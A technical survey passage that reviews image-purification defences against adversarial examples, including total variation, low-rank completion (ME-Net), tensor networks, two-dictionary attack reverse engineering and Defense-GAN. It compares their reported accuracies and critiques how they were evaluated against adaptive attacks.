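Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, combined total variation with randomness. Their defence drops each pixel value with probability ½ and looks for a simple image that agrees with the values that remain. If M is 1 at the surviving positions and 0 elsewhere, the recovered image z minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x')‖ + 0.03 · TV(z),

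where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Their version of total variation adds up the Euclidean lengths of the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. At the dropped positions only the penalty matters, so the solver fills them in from their surroundings. The surviving pixels still carry their share of the perturbation, and smoothing has to deal with that.

They solved this problem with the split Bregman method. It introduces a copy of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the penalty applies to the copy while the data-fitting term applies to the image. Each iteration fits the image with the copy held fixed, applies a thresholding step to the copy, and updates a running correction that forces the copy to match the image's pixel differences. Barbero and Sra call it essentially a variant of the alternating direction method of multipliers, a proximal method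 for objectives with several parts. Like the proximal gradient method, it replaces one hard minimisation with repeated simple ones, but it avoids computing the proximal operator of total variation itself.

Guo and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard network that classifies 76% of clean images correctly. They used four attacks and measured their strength as the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. They also tested several other transformations, including image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs.

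When the attacker knew the network but not the defence, and the network was trained only on ordinary images, total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30–40% accuracy, compared with almost none without a defence for most of the attacks. Retraining the network on transformed images improved accuracy greatly when the attacker still worked from the original ResNet-50, a setting described as black-box. At an attack strength of 0.06, a retrained ResNet-50 that averaged predictions from quilting and ten total variation reconstructions scored 64–66%. Adding random crops and switching to a different network raised this to 70–72%, compared with 75% on clean images.

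In the third situation, the attacker has the retrained network but does not know about the transformation. The table lists accuracies at a strength of 0.06 for total variation alone and for ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks computed against several networks.

| Attack | Total variation minimisation | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 80.3% |
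| One gradient-sign step | 31.4% | 69.2% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 41.0% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.7% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 48.4% | 22.2% |

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours total variation, because part of that defence is hidden from the attacker while nothing is hidden in the other column. All three situations are non-adaptive, since the attacks are never computed through the transformation. Guo and colleagues expected adaptive attacks to be difficult because the minimisation is hard to differentiate and the pixels are chosen at random.

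The adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues overcame both obstacles with its identity stand-in and averaging, and reduced the strongest defence to 0% accuracy. In a test on 1,000 random ImageNet images, it made the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class every time, which is harder than causing just any error. The perturbation had a relative length of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the strength in the table above.

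The paper gives the root-mean-square size of this perturbation as 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in its summary of results. Only 0.005 can be right, because pixel values do not exceed 1, so a perturbation with 1% of the image's length cannot have a root-mean-square size above 0.01.

### Low rank and singular value thresholding

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix Y as a sum of simple patterns,

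Y = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each pattern is a column uᵢ multiplied by a row vᵢᵀ. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the rows. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative and measure how much of each pattern Y contains. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. Minimising it directly is NP-hard in general, so defenders often use the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is convex. The nuclear norm relates to rank as the ℓ1 norm relates to the number of non-zero entries.

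Vertical stripes have rank 1 because every row is a multiple of the same row. A one-pixel-wide diagonal line across a square image has full rank, with every singular value equal to 1. The low-rank assumption therefore favours shapes aligned with the pixel grid, even though tilted objects are just as natural as upright ones.

The proximal operator of the nuclear norm, with weight τ, finds the matrix X that minimises

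τ‖X‖\* + ½‖X − Y‖²,

where ‖X‖\* is the nuclear norm and the second term sums the squared differences over all entries. Expanding the square gives ½‖X‖² + ½‖Y‖² − ⟨X, Y⟩. The penalty and ½‖X‖² depend only on the singular values of X, and ½‖Y‖² is fixed, so the patterns in X affect only the overlap ⟨X, Y⟩. Von Neumann's trace inequality says that this overlap is at most the sum of the products of the two matrices' singular values in decreasing order. X reaches that maximum by using the same patterns as Y. If sᵢ are the singular values of X, what remains is to minimise

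Σᵢ [ τsᵢ + ½(sᵢ − σᵢ)² ] with every sᵢ ≥ 0,

which is a separate soft thresholding problem for each singular value. The answer is sᵢ = max(σᵢ − τ, 0). Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, prove the same result by a different route, using subgradients (the generalisation of gradients to functions with corners).

For example, the 2 × 2 image with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a uniform image of brightness 2, with singular value 4, and a checkerboard of ±1, with singular value 2. Soft thresholding with τ = 2 removes the checkerboard but also halves the brightness of the uniform part to 1. Hard thresholding, which drops the smaller singular value and keeps the larger one unchanged, recovers the uniform image exactly. *Matrix Completion via Nonconvex Regularization* (2019) treats both as cases of one rule, in which the penalty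 on the singular values determines how they are thresholded.

Whether thresholding removes a perturbation depends on its shape as well as its size. If every entry of a 32 × 32 perturbation is ±8/255 with random signs, the largest singular value is only about 0.35, because the perturbation spreads over many patterns. A checkerboard with entries of the same magnitude is a single pattern with a singular value of 1.0. Thresholding at 0.4 would remove the random perturbation but leave 60% of the checkerboard. A higher threshold could remove the checkerboard and still preserve most of a uniform grey image of brightness 0.5, which has a singular value of 16, but it could also remove fine detail from a photograph, because that detail has small singular values too.

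Singular value thresholding can also fill in missing pixels if the data-fit term covers only the known ones. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size 1, which resets the known pixels to their observed values and leaves the current guesses for the others unchanged, and then thresholds the singular values. This is the Soft-Impute algorithm. A low nuclear norm gives sensible guesses. For example, if a 2 × 2 image has three known pixels of brightness 1 and an unknown fourth pixel b, its nuclear norm is √(3 + b² + 2|b − 1|), which is 2.24 at b = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at b = 1, where the image is uniform.

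Cai and colleagues cite Candès and Recht's theorem that most n × n matrices of rank r can be recovered exactly from at least C·n^(6/5)·r·log n randomly placed entries, where C is a constant. The theorem is of little use for small images. Even if C were 1, a 32 × 32 matrix of rank 5 would need 1,109 entries, more than the 1,024 it has. The theorem also assumes that the matrix is exactly low-rank and the known entries are correct, and an attacked photograph meets neither condition.

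### Masking an image and completing the matrix

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a defence on matrix completion. They argued that random masking would break up the perturbation and that completion would restore the global structure that people rely on. To support the low-rank assumption, they found that fewer than five singular values account for 90% of the energy (the sum of squared pixel values) in most CIFAR-10 images.

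That measure is too coarse to show that perturbations separate from images. A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has a length of about 28, and a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7, so it has at most 0.4% of the image's energy. The measure ignores 10% of the image's energy, which is at least 25 times the perturbation's. Keeping only the first few singular values would discard far more of the image than of the attack, and keeping enough to preserve the detail might preserve the attack as well.

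ME-Net places the three colour channels side by side in one matrix. During training it applies ten random masks to each image, completes each masked version and trains the classifier on the completed images. At test time it uses one random mask. Most of the experiments use nuclear norm minimisation to complete the matrix. Universal singular value thresholding, which computes one decomposition and discards the small singular values, is faster.

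Yang and colleagues reported that ME-Net, without adversarial training, had 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 1,000-step PGD attack of size 8/255 that used the identity function as a stand-in for the recovery step. Their reimplementation of total variation minimisation scored 0.4% under a 100-step version of the attack. With adversarial training, ME-Net reached 52.8% on a ResNet-18, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. On a wider network, the figures were 55.1% and 46.8%. Clean accuracy was also higher with ME-Net, at 85.5% compared with 79.4% for adversarial training alone.

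Yang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. One computed the perturbation on the completed image, and the other confined the gradient to the image's main singular patterns. They reduced the accuracy of the model without adversarial training to 41.5% and 64.9%, so neither improved on the existing attack. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) suggested the missing attack, which would combine the stand-in with averaging over the random masks, as Athalye and colleagues had done against earlier defences.

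Tramèr and colleagues tried this combination in 2020. At every step, they followed the average of the gradients for 40 different masks. The table compares the result with attacks that use one mask per step. The single-mask figure for nuclear norm minimisation comes from Yang and colleagues.

| ME-Net model on CIFAR-10 | One mask per step | Average over 40 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, standard training | 40.8% | 13% |
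| Singular value thresholding, standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Singular value thresholding, adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same ResNet-18 network keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak. It followed the gradient for one random mask at a time and probably did not find perturbations close to the worst case.

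Tramèr and colleagues investigated why the other models kept 13–15% accuracy instead of falling to near zero. When they attacked the classifier without the recovery step, they could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and completed images had made the classifier itself mildly robust. They also found that singular value thresholding left the masked images almost unchanged, with the gaps still in them. Most of the remaining robustness in this version of ME-Net therefore came from the unusual training data, and the low-rank recovery contributed little.

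Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, blamed the nuclear norm, which in their view approximates rank too poorly to preserve the structure of objects. Their penalty is

Σᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢ² / 2s²)),

which approaches the true rank as s shrinks. They start with s equal to the largest singular value, where the function is smooth and easier to minimise, and then reduce it in stages so that each solution serves as the starting point for the next. They add a smoothness term, which they call total variation although it sums squared differences. Squaring makes one jump of 1 cost ten times as much as ten steps of 0.1, so this term blurs edges that ordinary total variation would keep. The algorithm holds a random half of the pixels fixed while it re-estimates the rest, and then swaps the two halves. Every pixel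 therefore gets a new value, including those that carried the perturbation through the first round.

This method scored 43.6% on CIFAR-10 under the PGD attack, compared with 31.3% for ME-Net, when the networks were trained on ordinary images and the attack did not account for the defence. When the networks were retrained and the attack used a stand-in for the recovery step, Zhao and colleagues reported 68.5%, compared with 59.8% for ME-Net. But that attack took only seven steps, and they do not report averaging over random masks. Their 59.8% for ME-Net is higher than the 52.8% that Yang and colleagues measured for their own adversarially trained ResNet-18 after 1,000 steps. The 68.5% probably overstates the method's robustness for the same reasons that ME-Net's original results did.

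### Why a good fit also restores the perturbation

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the low-rank idea from matrices to tensor networks, which represent a large array by multiplying many small ones. In the version it builds on, eight successive choices of quadrant locate a pixel in a 256 × 256 image. Each choice selects one small matrix, and the product of the eight matrices is the pixel's value. The sizes of the matrices serve as the rank. The method needs no training data because it fits the matrices to each image from scratch.

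The usual way to fit them is to minimise the squared distance to the observed image. Lin and colleagues explain that this suits Gaussian noise but not attacks. The fit reproduces whatever reduces the distance, and adversarial perturbations often follow the statistics of natural images, so they behave more like features than noise. A closer fit therefore reproduces more of the perturbation. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 supports this. The similarity column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio between clean images and their reconstructions.

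| Method | Similarity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor ring | 40.6 dB | 94.3% | 1.0% |
| Tensor train | 31.1 dB | 87.3% | 36.1% |
| Quantised tensor train | 29.5 dB | 84.6% | 51.6% |
| Earlier coarse-to-fine tensor train | 29.3 dB | 80.9% | 44.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 29.1 dB | 82.2% | 55.3% |

The tensor ring reproduces its input almost perfectly and gives hardly any protection. The other methods protect more but lose detail that the classifier uses. The new method outperforms an ordinary quantised tensor train by 3.7 percentage points, or 19 of the 512 test images.

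Their remedy works from coarse to fine. It enlarges the image to 256 × 256 pixels, averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels to get a 128 × 128 version, and fits a tensor train to that by least squares. It then enlarges the result and uses it as a reference P while recovering the full-size image y. At this stage it minimises

‖x' − (y + δ)‖ + ‖P − y‖,

where x' is the enlarged attacked image and δ is an auxiliary change of at most 0.1 per pixel, which the algorithm updates repeatedly using a measure of structural similarity. Because y + δ has to match the attacked image and y alone does not, part of the mismatch can stay in δ, much as e absorbs the perturbation in the general recovery problem. The second term keeps y close to the coarse version.

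Lin and colleagues justify the coarse stage with the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values tend towards a Gaussian distribution. They found that perturbations on ImageNet images looked more Gaussian after repeated averaging. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that is constant across each block, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The argument also fits the CIFAR-10 experiments poorly. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 256 × 256 turns each original pixel into about 64, so a 2 × 2 average mostly combines copies of one pixel or interpolations between neighbours. The resulting "coarse" image is 128 × 128, still four times the original resolution in each direction.

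With an ordinary classifier, they reported 55.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 68.2% with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. With an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit was 72.9%, up from 67.7% for that classifier alone. They also reported 44.3% on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, and 42.8% on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. Recovery took 12 to 14 seconds per image.

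These attacks were probably not adaptive. Lin and colleagues used AutoAttack and a PGD attack that averages over randomness, but do not say that either one computed gradients through the recovery step or used a stand-in for it. The 55.3% in their main comparison also matches the figure in the table above, where every method starts from attacked images that reduce the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. This suggests that they attacked the classifier alone and then ran recovery on the attacked images. An adaptive version of their PGD attack, with 200 steps and 20 samples per step, would take about 290 days for 512 images at 12.4 seconds per recovery, unless they processed many images at once.

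They argue that the method is hard to attack because it has no fixed parameters and builds a new representation for every input. But the procedure is fixed, and an attacker can run it. If the attacks were non-adaptive, the result with the adversarially trained classifier is especially doubtful. AutoAttack returns an image unchanged when it fails, so about two-thirds of the "attacked" images would have been clean, and small random changes to the rest could explain a gain of five points.

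## Separating image and attack with two dictionaries

A smoothness or low-rank prior describes only the image, so recovery keeps any part of the perturbation that is also smooth or low-rank. The hard thresholding defence also describes the perturbation, but as a combination of single pixels, so it works only when the attacker changes a few of them. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) instead try to express a new perturbation as a combination of perturbations produced by attacking the training images. A perturbation that changes every pixel can then have a simple description.

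The method estimates the clean image, its class and the type of attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). Thaker and colleagues present it mainly as a way to analyse attacks, but they also compare it with defences.

### The two dictionaries

The image dictionary Dₛ has training images as its columns, with one block of columns per class. The attack dictionary Dₐ has perturbations of training images as its columns, with one block for each combination of class and attack type. All columns have length 1. The model is

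x' = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ,

where only one block of cₛ and one block of cₐ should be non-zero. An attacked 7, for example, should need only images of 7s and one type of attack on 7s. Within those two blocks, any number of coefficients may be non-zero.

For MNIST this gives 10 image blocks and 30 attack blocks. Thaker and colleagues sample 200 training images per block, so the two dictionaries have about 8,000 columns in total, while each image has 784 pixels. Many combinations of columns can therefore reproduce any given image.

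The assumption about images suits faces well because photographs of one person under different lighting lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so a weighted sum of existing photographs can approximate a new one. Handwritten digits do not form such a subspace, but a combination of similar training digits can still be a reasonable local approximation. If this approximation is too crude, a generator can replace the image dictionary.

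### Why attacks on different images might be related

The structure of ReLU networks motivates the attack dictionary. These networks alternate linear maps with an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. They divide the space of images into regions where the same units are zero for every image, so within a region the network reduces to a linear map plus a constant, f(x) = Pᵀx + q. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is Ph, where h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. P has one column per class, so on MNIST all the loss gradients in a region lie in a subspace of at most 10 dimensions, out of a possible 784.

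A one-step ℓ2 attack moves the image along the gradient. If the gradients at the training images in a region span the subspace containing all gradients in that region, some linear combination of the ℓ2 attacks on those images exactly matches the attack on any new image there.

Thaker and colleagues argue that one training image of the same class in the region is enough, which is true for two classes but not in general. With the usual cross-entropy loss, h contains the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. With two classes, if the wrong one has probability p, then h = (−p, p), and the gradients for images of the same class are all parallel. With three classes, h = (−p₂ − p₃, p₂, p₃), so the gradients can span two dimensions, and it may take two training images to match a new one, or nine if there are ten classes.

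They also expect a test image to share its region with a training image, citing evidence that networks can learn large linear regions. However, they trained their own networks in the ordinary way and do not report how often images share a region.

### From gradients to signs

This argument does not carry over to ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the signs of the gradient. Suppose two training images have gradients (3, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 1), and a test image has their average, (1, 1, 1). The test image's ℓ2 attack is a combination of the training images' ℓ2 attacks. The training images' ℓ∞ attacks have directions (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and in every combination of these the first two entries are equal and opposite. The test image's ℓ∞ attack has direction (1, 1, 1), so no combination can match it.

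In the worst case, taking signs completely destroys the gradients' low-dimensional structure. As a gradient turns through half a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, each pixel's entry changes sign once. If no two entries change sign together, consecutive sign vectors differ in only one pixel. Subtracting consecutive sign vectors then gives, for each pixel, a vector that is nonzero only at that pixel, so the sign vectors span the whole space of images.

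Actual gradients within a region probably cover a much narrower range of directions. When one wrong class dominates, they are nearly parallel and most of their signs agree. A block of 200 sign vectors may then approximate a new sign vector well, but the network's linearity does not guarantee it.

One-step ℓ1 attacks have a similar problem. They change only the pixel with the largest gradient, so the dictionary can reproduce such an attack only if it contains one on the same pixel. Thaker and colleagues use a sparse ℓ1 attack from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), which changes several pixels per step because the one-pixel version is very inefficient. Their main attacks all use PGD, with 100 or 200 steps on MNIST. A PGD attack can cross many regions and combine their gradients, which the argument for a single region does not cover.

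### The objective and block soft thresholding

Let cₛ[i] be the coefficients for images of class i, and cₐ[i][j] the coefficients for attacks of type j on that class. The method minimises

½‖x' − Dₛcₛ − Dₐcₐ‖² + λₛ Σᵢ ‖cₛ[i]‖ + λₐ Σᵢⱼ ‖cₐ[i][j]‖.

This is the general recovery problem with u = Dₛcₛ and e = Dₐcₐ. Each penalty is the sum of the blocks' unsquared Euclidean norms, which is a convex substitute for the number of non-zero blocks.

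The proximal operator treats each block separately. For a block w and weight λ, it minimises

λ‖c‖ + ½‖c − w‖².

Among all vectors c of a given length s, the closest to w is the one that points in the same direction. Only the length is left to choose, so the problem becomes minimising λs + ½(s − ‖w‖)² over s ≥ 0. This is ordinary soft thresholding of a single number, with the answer s = max(‖w‖ − λ, 0). The operator therefore returns

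c = max(1 − λ/‖w‖, 0) · w,

or zero if w is zero. With threshold 1, the block (3, 4) has length 5, which shrinks to 4, so it becomes (2.4, 3.2). The block (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes zero. Small entries survive if the rest of their block is large. For example, (2.4, 0.7) becomes (1.44, 0.42), whereas entry-by-entry soft thresholding would delete the 0.7.

Let r = x' − Dₛcₛ − Dₐcₐ be the residual. Each proximal gradient iteration adds t·Dₛ[i]ᵀr to each block cₛ[i] and applies block soft thresholding with threshold tλₛ. The attack coefficients get the same update with Dₐ and λₐ.

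### Solving for a few blocks at a time

Updating all 40 MNIST blocks at every iteration would be wasteful if only two should be non-zero. The thresholding rule shows which blocks to skip. An image block at zero stays there exactly when ‖Dₛ[i]ᵀr‖ ≤ λₛ, and the same test applies to attack blocks with λₐ in place of λₛ. If both weights are large enough, every block is zero and the residual r is x'.

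Thaker and colleagues' active-set homotopy algorithm starts from this all-zero solution. In each round, it

- computes the residual and finds the largest value of ‖Dₛ[i]ᵀr‖ and of ‖Dₐ[i][j]ᵀr‖,
- sets λₛ and λₐ to a fixed fraction of these two values,
- adds the corresponding image and attack blocks to the active set, and
- solves the problem using only the active blocks.

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new image block or no new attack block. "Homotopy" refers to following the solution as the weights change. For an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, the solution moves in straight segments, so an algorithm can compute exactly where the next coefficient becomes nonzero. With blocks the path is curved, and the fixed fraction is a heuristic replacement for that exact calculation. Thaker and colleagues solve the small problems with SCS, a general-purpose convex solver, running it for at most 50 iterations.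 A proximal gradient method with block soft thresholding could solve them too.

### When the right blocks win

The recovery theorem covers an idealised problem in which the dictionaries reproduce x' exactly and the solver minimises the sum of the block lengths. It compares two angles. If each block has m columns, the angular distance from a vector v to a dictionary D is

θ(v, D) = arccos( (1/√m) · maxᵢ ‖D[i]ᵀv‖ / ‖v‖ ).

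For blocks with a single column, this is the angle between v and the nearest column, ignoring sign. For larger blocks, it uses the root-mean-square cosine between v and the columns of the best-matching block.

Let D⁺ contain the correct image block and the correct attack block, let S be the subspace they span, and let D⁻ contain the wrong blocks. The covering radius γ(D⁺) is the largest angular distance from any vector in S to D⁺, so it measures how well the correct blocks cover their own subspace. The solver finds the correct class and attack type if

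γ(D⁺) < θ(S, D⁻),

where θ(S, D⁻) is the smallest angular distance from any vector in S to D⁻. In words, the direction that the correct blocks cover worst must still be closer to them than any direction in S is to a wrong block.

The proof shows that the smallest possible penalty is at most ‖x'‖/(√m·cos γ) with the correct blocks and at least ‖x'‖/(√m·cos θ) with the wrong ones. The second bound is larger when γ < θ. The paper's definition of D⁻ leaves out attacks of the correct type on other classes, but D⁻ should include them for the guarantee to rule out every wrong solution.

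A three-pixel example with one column per block shows what can go wrong. The correct image column is (1, 0, 0) and the correct attack column is (0, 1, 0), so the worst-covered direction is halfway between them and γ is 45°. The condition holds if the other class's image column is (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), which is 53° from the nearest vector in S, but fails if that column is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lies in S. In the second case, the attacked image (1, 0.5, 0) has a correct explanation with a penalty of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but the sum of 0.625 times each class's image column gives the same image with a penalty of 1.25. The minimiser is an equal mixture of the two classes, because the attack moved the image towards the wrong one.

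The condition is very hard to meet for real images. If d perpendicular directions span S, the squared cosines between them and the 2m columns of D⁺ add up to 2m, so at least one direction contributes at most 2m/d. Therefore cos γ is at most √(2/d). If the two correct blocks contain 400 independent columns, d = 400 and γ is at least 86°. Because S also contains every clean training image of the correct class, the condition requires the root-mean-square cosine between such an image and the images of any other digit to be below 0.07. Digits occupy the same central area and have no negative pixels, so their cosines are far higher.

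The theorem therefore almost certainly does not apply to the MNIST experiment, and Thaker and colleagues do not report either angle for their data. A second theorem requires the separation only at certain extreme points of a set defined by D⁺, so it could apply where the first does not.

### Results on faces

The experiments use MNIST and the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains photographs of 38 people's faces under varied lighting. To classify an image, the method subtracts the estimated attack and picks the class whose image block leaves the smallest residual. Thaker and colleagues compare this method with a version that has no attack dictionary.

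| Attack on Yale B | Undefended network | Image blocks only | Image and attack blocks | Attack type identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, limit 0.02 | 15.1% | 79% | 97% | 52% |
| ℓ2, limit 0.75 | 4.2% | 51% | 96% | 76% |
| ℓ1, limit 15 | 53.7% | 81% | 96% | 39% |
| Average | 24.3% | 70.3% | 96.3% | 55.7% |

With both dictionaries, average accuracy under attack is 96.3%, the same as the undefended network's accuracy on clean images. Much of the protection comes from replacing the network with a classifier that compares faces directly, but adding the attack blocks raises accuracy by another 26 percentage points. The strength of the ℓ∞ attack is unclear because the appendix gives its limit as 0.1 instead of 0.02.

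The attack blocks matter even more when the original network classifies the recovered image. Its accuracy is 91% with both dictionaries but only 2.3% with image blocks alone, about the same as random guessing among 38 people. Using image blocks alone often identifies the right person but does not rebuild a face the network can recognise.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with a neural network trained to remove perturbations (*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*). When they trained it only to reduce pixel error, the classifier gave its output the same label as the clean image in just 42.8% of cases. They added a training term that rewards matching predictions, both for the recovered image and for the clean image plus the estimated perturbation.

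### Results on digits and the comparison with adversarial training

For MNIST, Thaker and colleagues compare their method with networks adversarially trained on one or several attack types. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, studied three ways to combine ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in training. The first runs all three attacks and trains on the strongest result, and the second trains on all the results. The third, their own multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation by trying a move for each of the three size limits at every step and keeping the one that raises the loss most. It has the best average accuracy of the three in Thaker and colleagues' comparison.

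| Attack on MNIST | Undefended network | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | Multi steepest descent | Image blocks only | Image and attack blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 92% | 94% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | 0.03% | 90.3% | 62.7% | 54% | 77.3% |
| ℓ2, limit 2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 76% | 85.3% |
| ℓ1, limit 10 | 42.0% | 61.8% | 70.4% | 75% | 86.0% |
| Average under attack | 28.7% | 73.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 82.8% |

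The two-dictionary method has the highest average accuracy under attack, although specialised training is 13 points better against ℓ∞ attacks. Using the original network to classify the recovered image easily fixes the method's lower accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy rises to 99%, and the average under attack is almost unchanged at 82.6%.

However, the comparison gives recovery an advantage. The figures for the trained networks match those published by Maini and colleagues, whose attacks targeted each trained network directly, whereas the attacks on the two-dictionary method targeted the undefended network. Maini and colleagues also restarted most attacks ten times, and found that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5–10%. Thaker and colleagues used the same limits, step sizes and numbers of steps, but do not mention restarts.

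Averaging over three attacks can also hide serious weaknesses. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks has a higher average than multi steepest descent. Yet when Maini and colleagues counted an image as correct only if it survived every attack in a larger collection, that network scored 3.7% and multi steepest descent scored 58.4%. That collection included gradient-free attacks, which were especially effective against the ℓ∞-trained network. Thaker and colleagues do not report a worst-case score for their method.

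The experiments included three attacks that are not in the dictionary. One is an ℓ∞ attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps. The other two, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack called decoupled direction and norm, look for small ℓ2 perturbations. The undefended network scored almost zero on all three.

| New attack on MNIST | Image blocks only | Image and attack blocks | Attack type identified |
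|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ℓ∞ | 59.5% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 89.1% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Decoupled direction and norm, ℓ2 | 88.8% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| Average | 79.1% | 82.9% | 65.7% |

The attack dictionary helps against the momentum attack, which closely resembles the ℓ∞ PGD attack, but slightly reduces accuracy against the other two. Those two are designed to change the image as little as possible, so the image blocks can probably leave out most of the change without the attack dictionary.

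### Identifying the type of attack

The method is much worse at identifying the attack type than at classifying the image. It picks the right type for 55.7% of attacked faces and 51.9% of attacked MNIST digits, while random guessing among the three types would be right 33% of the time. On the digits, it identifies 73.2% of ℓ∞ attacks but only 46% of ℓ2 attacks and 36.6% of ℓ1 attacks. As attacks get stronger, the method identifies their type more often but classifies fewer digits correctly.

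Some confusion between attack types is unavoidable because they start from the same gradient. For the gradient (1, 1, 1), an ℓ∞ attack with limit 1 and an ℓ2 attack with limit √3 produce the same perturbation. In higher dimensions exact matches are unlikely, but the directions can still be close. If the gradient's entries followed a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the angle between the gradient and its sign vector would be about 37°.

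*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves a more general result for linear models. It describes attackers by their knowledge of the model, the changes they can make and their objective. For any observed attack and any choice of two of these, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal, so the attacker cannot be identified from the attack alone. A wrong guess can still be useful. In the paper's experiments with linear and polynomial models, defences based on the inferred attacker achieved about 90–100% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the true attacker. The face results fit this pattern, since the method correctly classifies 97% of the images under ℓ∞ attack but identifies the attack type for only 52%.

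A classifier trained on labelled attacks can do better when its training data includes every possible attack type. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports 97% accuracy at identifying the algorithm behind attacks on a network intrusion detector, but warns that this accuracy does not extend to algorithms missing from the training data. The two-dictionary method has a similar limit because it always returns one of its three attack types.

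### The missing adaptive test

All the attacks in Thaker and colleagues' experiments, including the three new ones, target only the neural network. Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports an adaptive attack on the recovery step.

The attack dictionary assumes a non-adaptive attacker. Its columns come from gradients of the network's loss, and the ReLU argument relates new attacks to old ones only if they follow gradients of the same loss. An attacker who differentiates through the recovery step follows a different gradient, so the perturbation may not lie near the dictionary's attack blocks. The attacker could also add a faint combination of training images from another class, which the image dictionary can represent with a single block from that wrong class.

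## Proximal gradient recovery with an image generator

The two-dictionary method rebuilds an image as a weighted sum of training images. That works for faces under varied lighting, but a weighted sum of photographs of different dogs is blurry. An image generator can do better because its outputs can follow a curved surface in the space of images instead of a flat subspace. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) replaces the image dictionary with a generator and keeps the attack dictionary. It extends Defense-GAN, an older defence that uses only a generator and that attackers have since broken.

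### The search in Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones, until the generator's images resemble the training data. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains such a generator G on clean images only. To classify an image x', the defence minimises ‖x' − G(z)‖² over the latent code z by gradient descent from several random starts, then passes the best-fitting G(z) to the classifier. The main experiments use ten starts of 200 gradient steps each. The objective has no penalty term, so the search needs no proximal operator.

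They expected clean images to lie close to the generator's range (the set of images it can produce) and attacked images to lie further away. Near a solution, the range looks like a flat sheet with as many dimensions as the latent code has entries. An exact search finds the nearest point on the sheet, which removes the part of the perturbation at right angles to the sheet and keeps the part along it. Random noise on an MNIST image spreads over 784 dimensions, so a 100-dimensional sheet keeps only about 13% of the noise's squared length. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that runs entirely along the sheet, and the search then removes none of it.

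Some of the perturbation remains after a thorough search, even when the attacker did not know about the defence. Samangouei and colleagues attacked a substitute network on MNIST with a single gradient-sign step of size 0.3, and varied the number of search steps.

| Gradient steps | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
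| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

More steps always help on clean images. On attacked images, accuracy peaks at around 400 steps and then falls, because the search starts to reproduce the perturbation as well as the digit. Stopping early therefore acts as an extra prior outside the objective. The best stopping point depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that a defender may find it hard to tune without knowing the attack.

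The number of random starts matters even more. With 100 steps, accuracy on clean digits was 70% with one start and 99.7% with twenty. The generator and classifier were the same in both cases, so most of the single-start errors must come from the search. A single run of gradient descent often ends at a code for the wrong digit or needs more than 100 steps.

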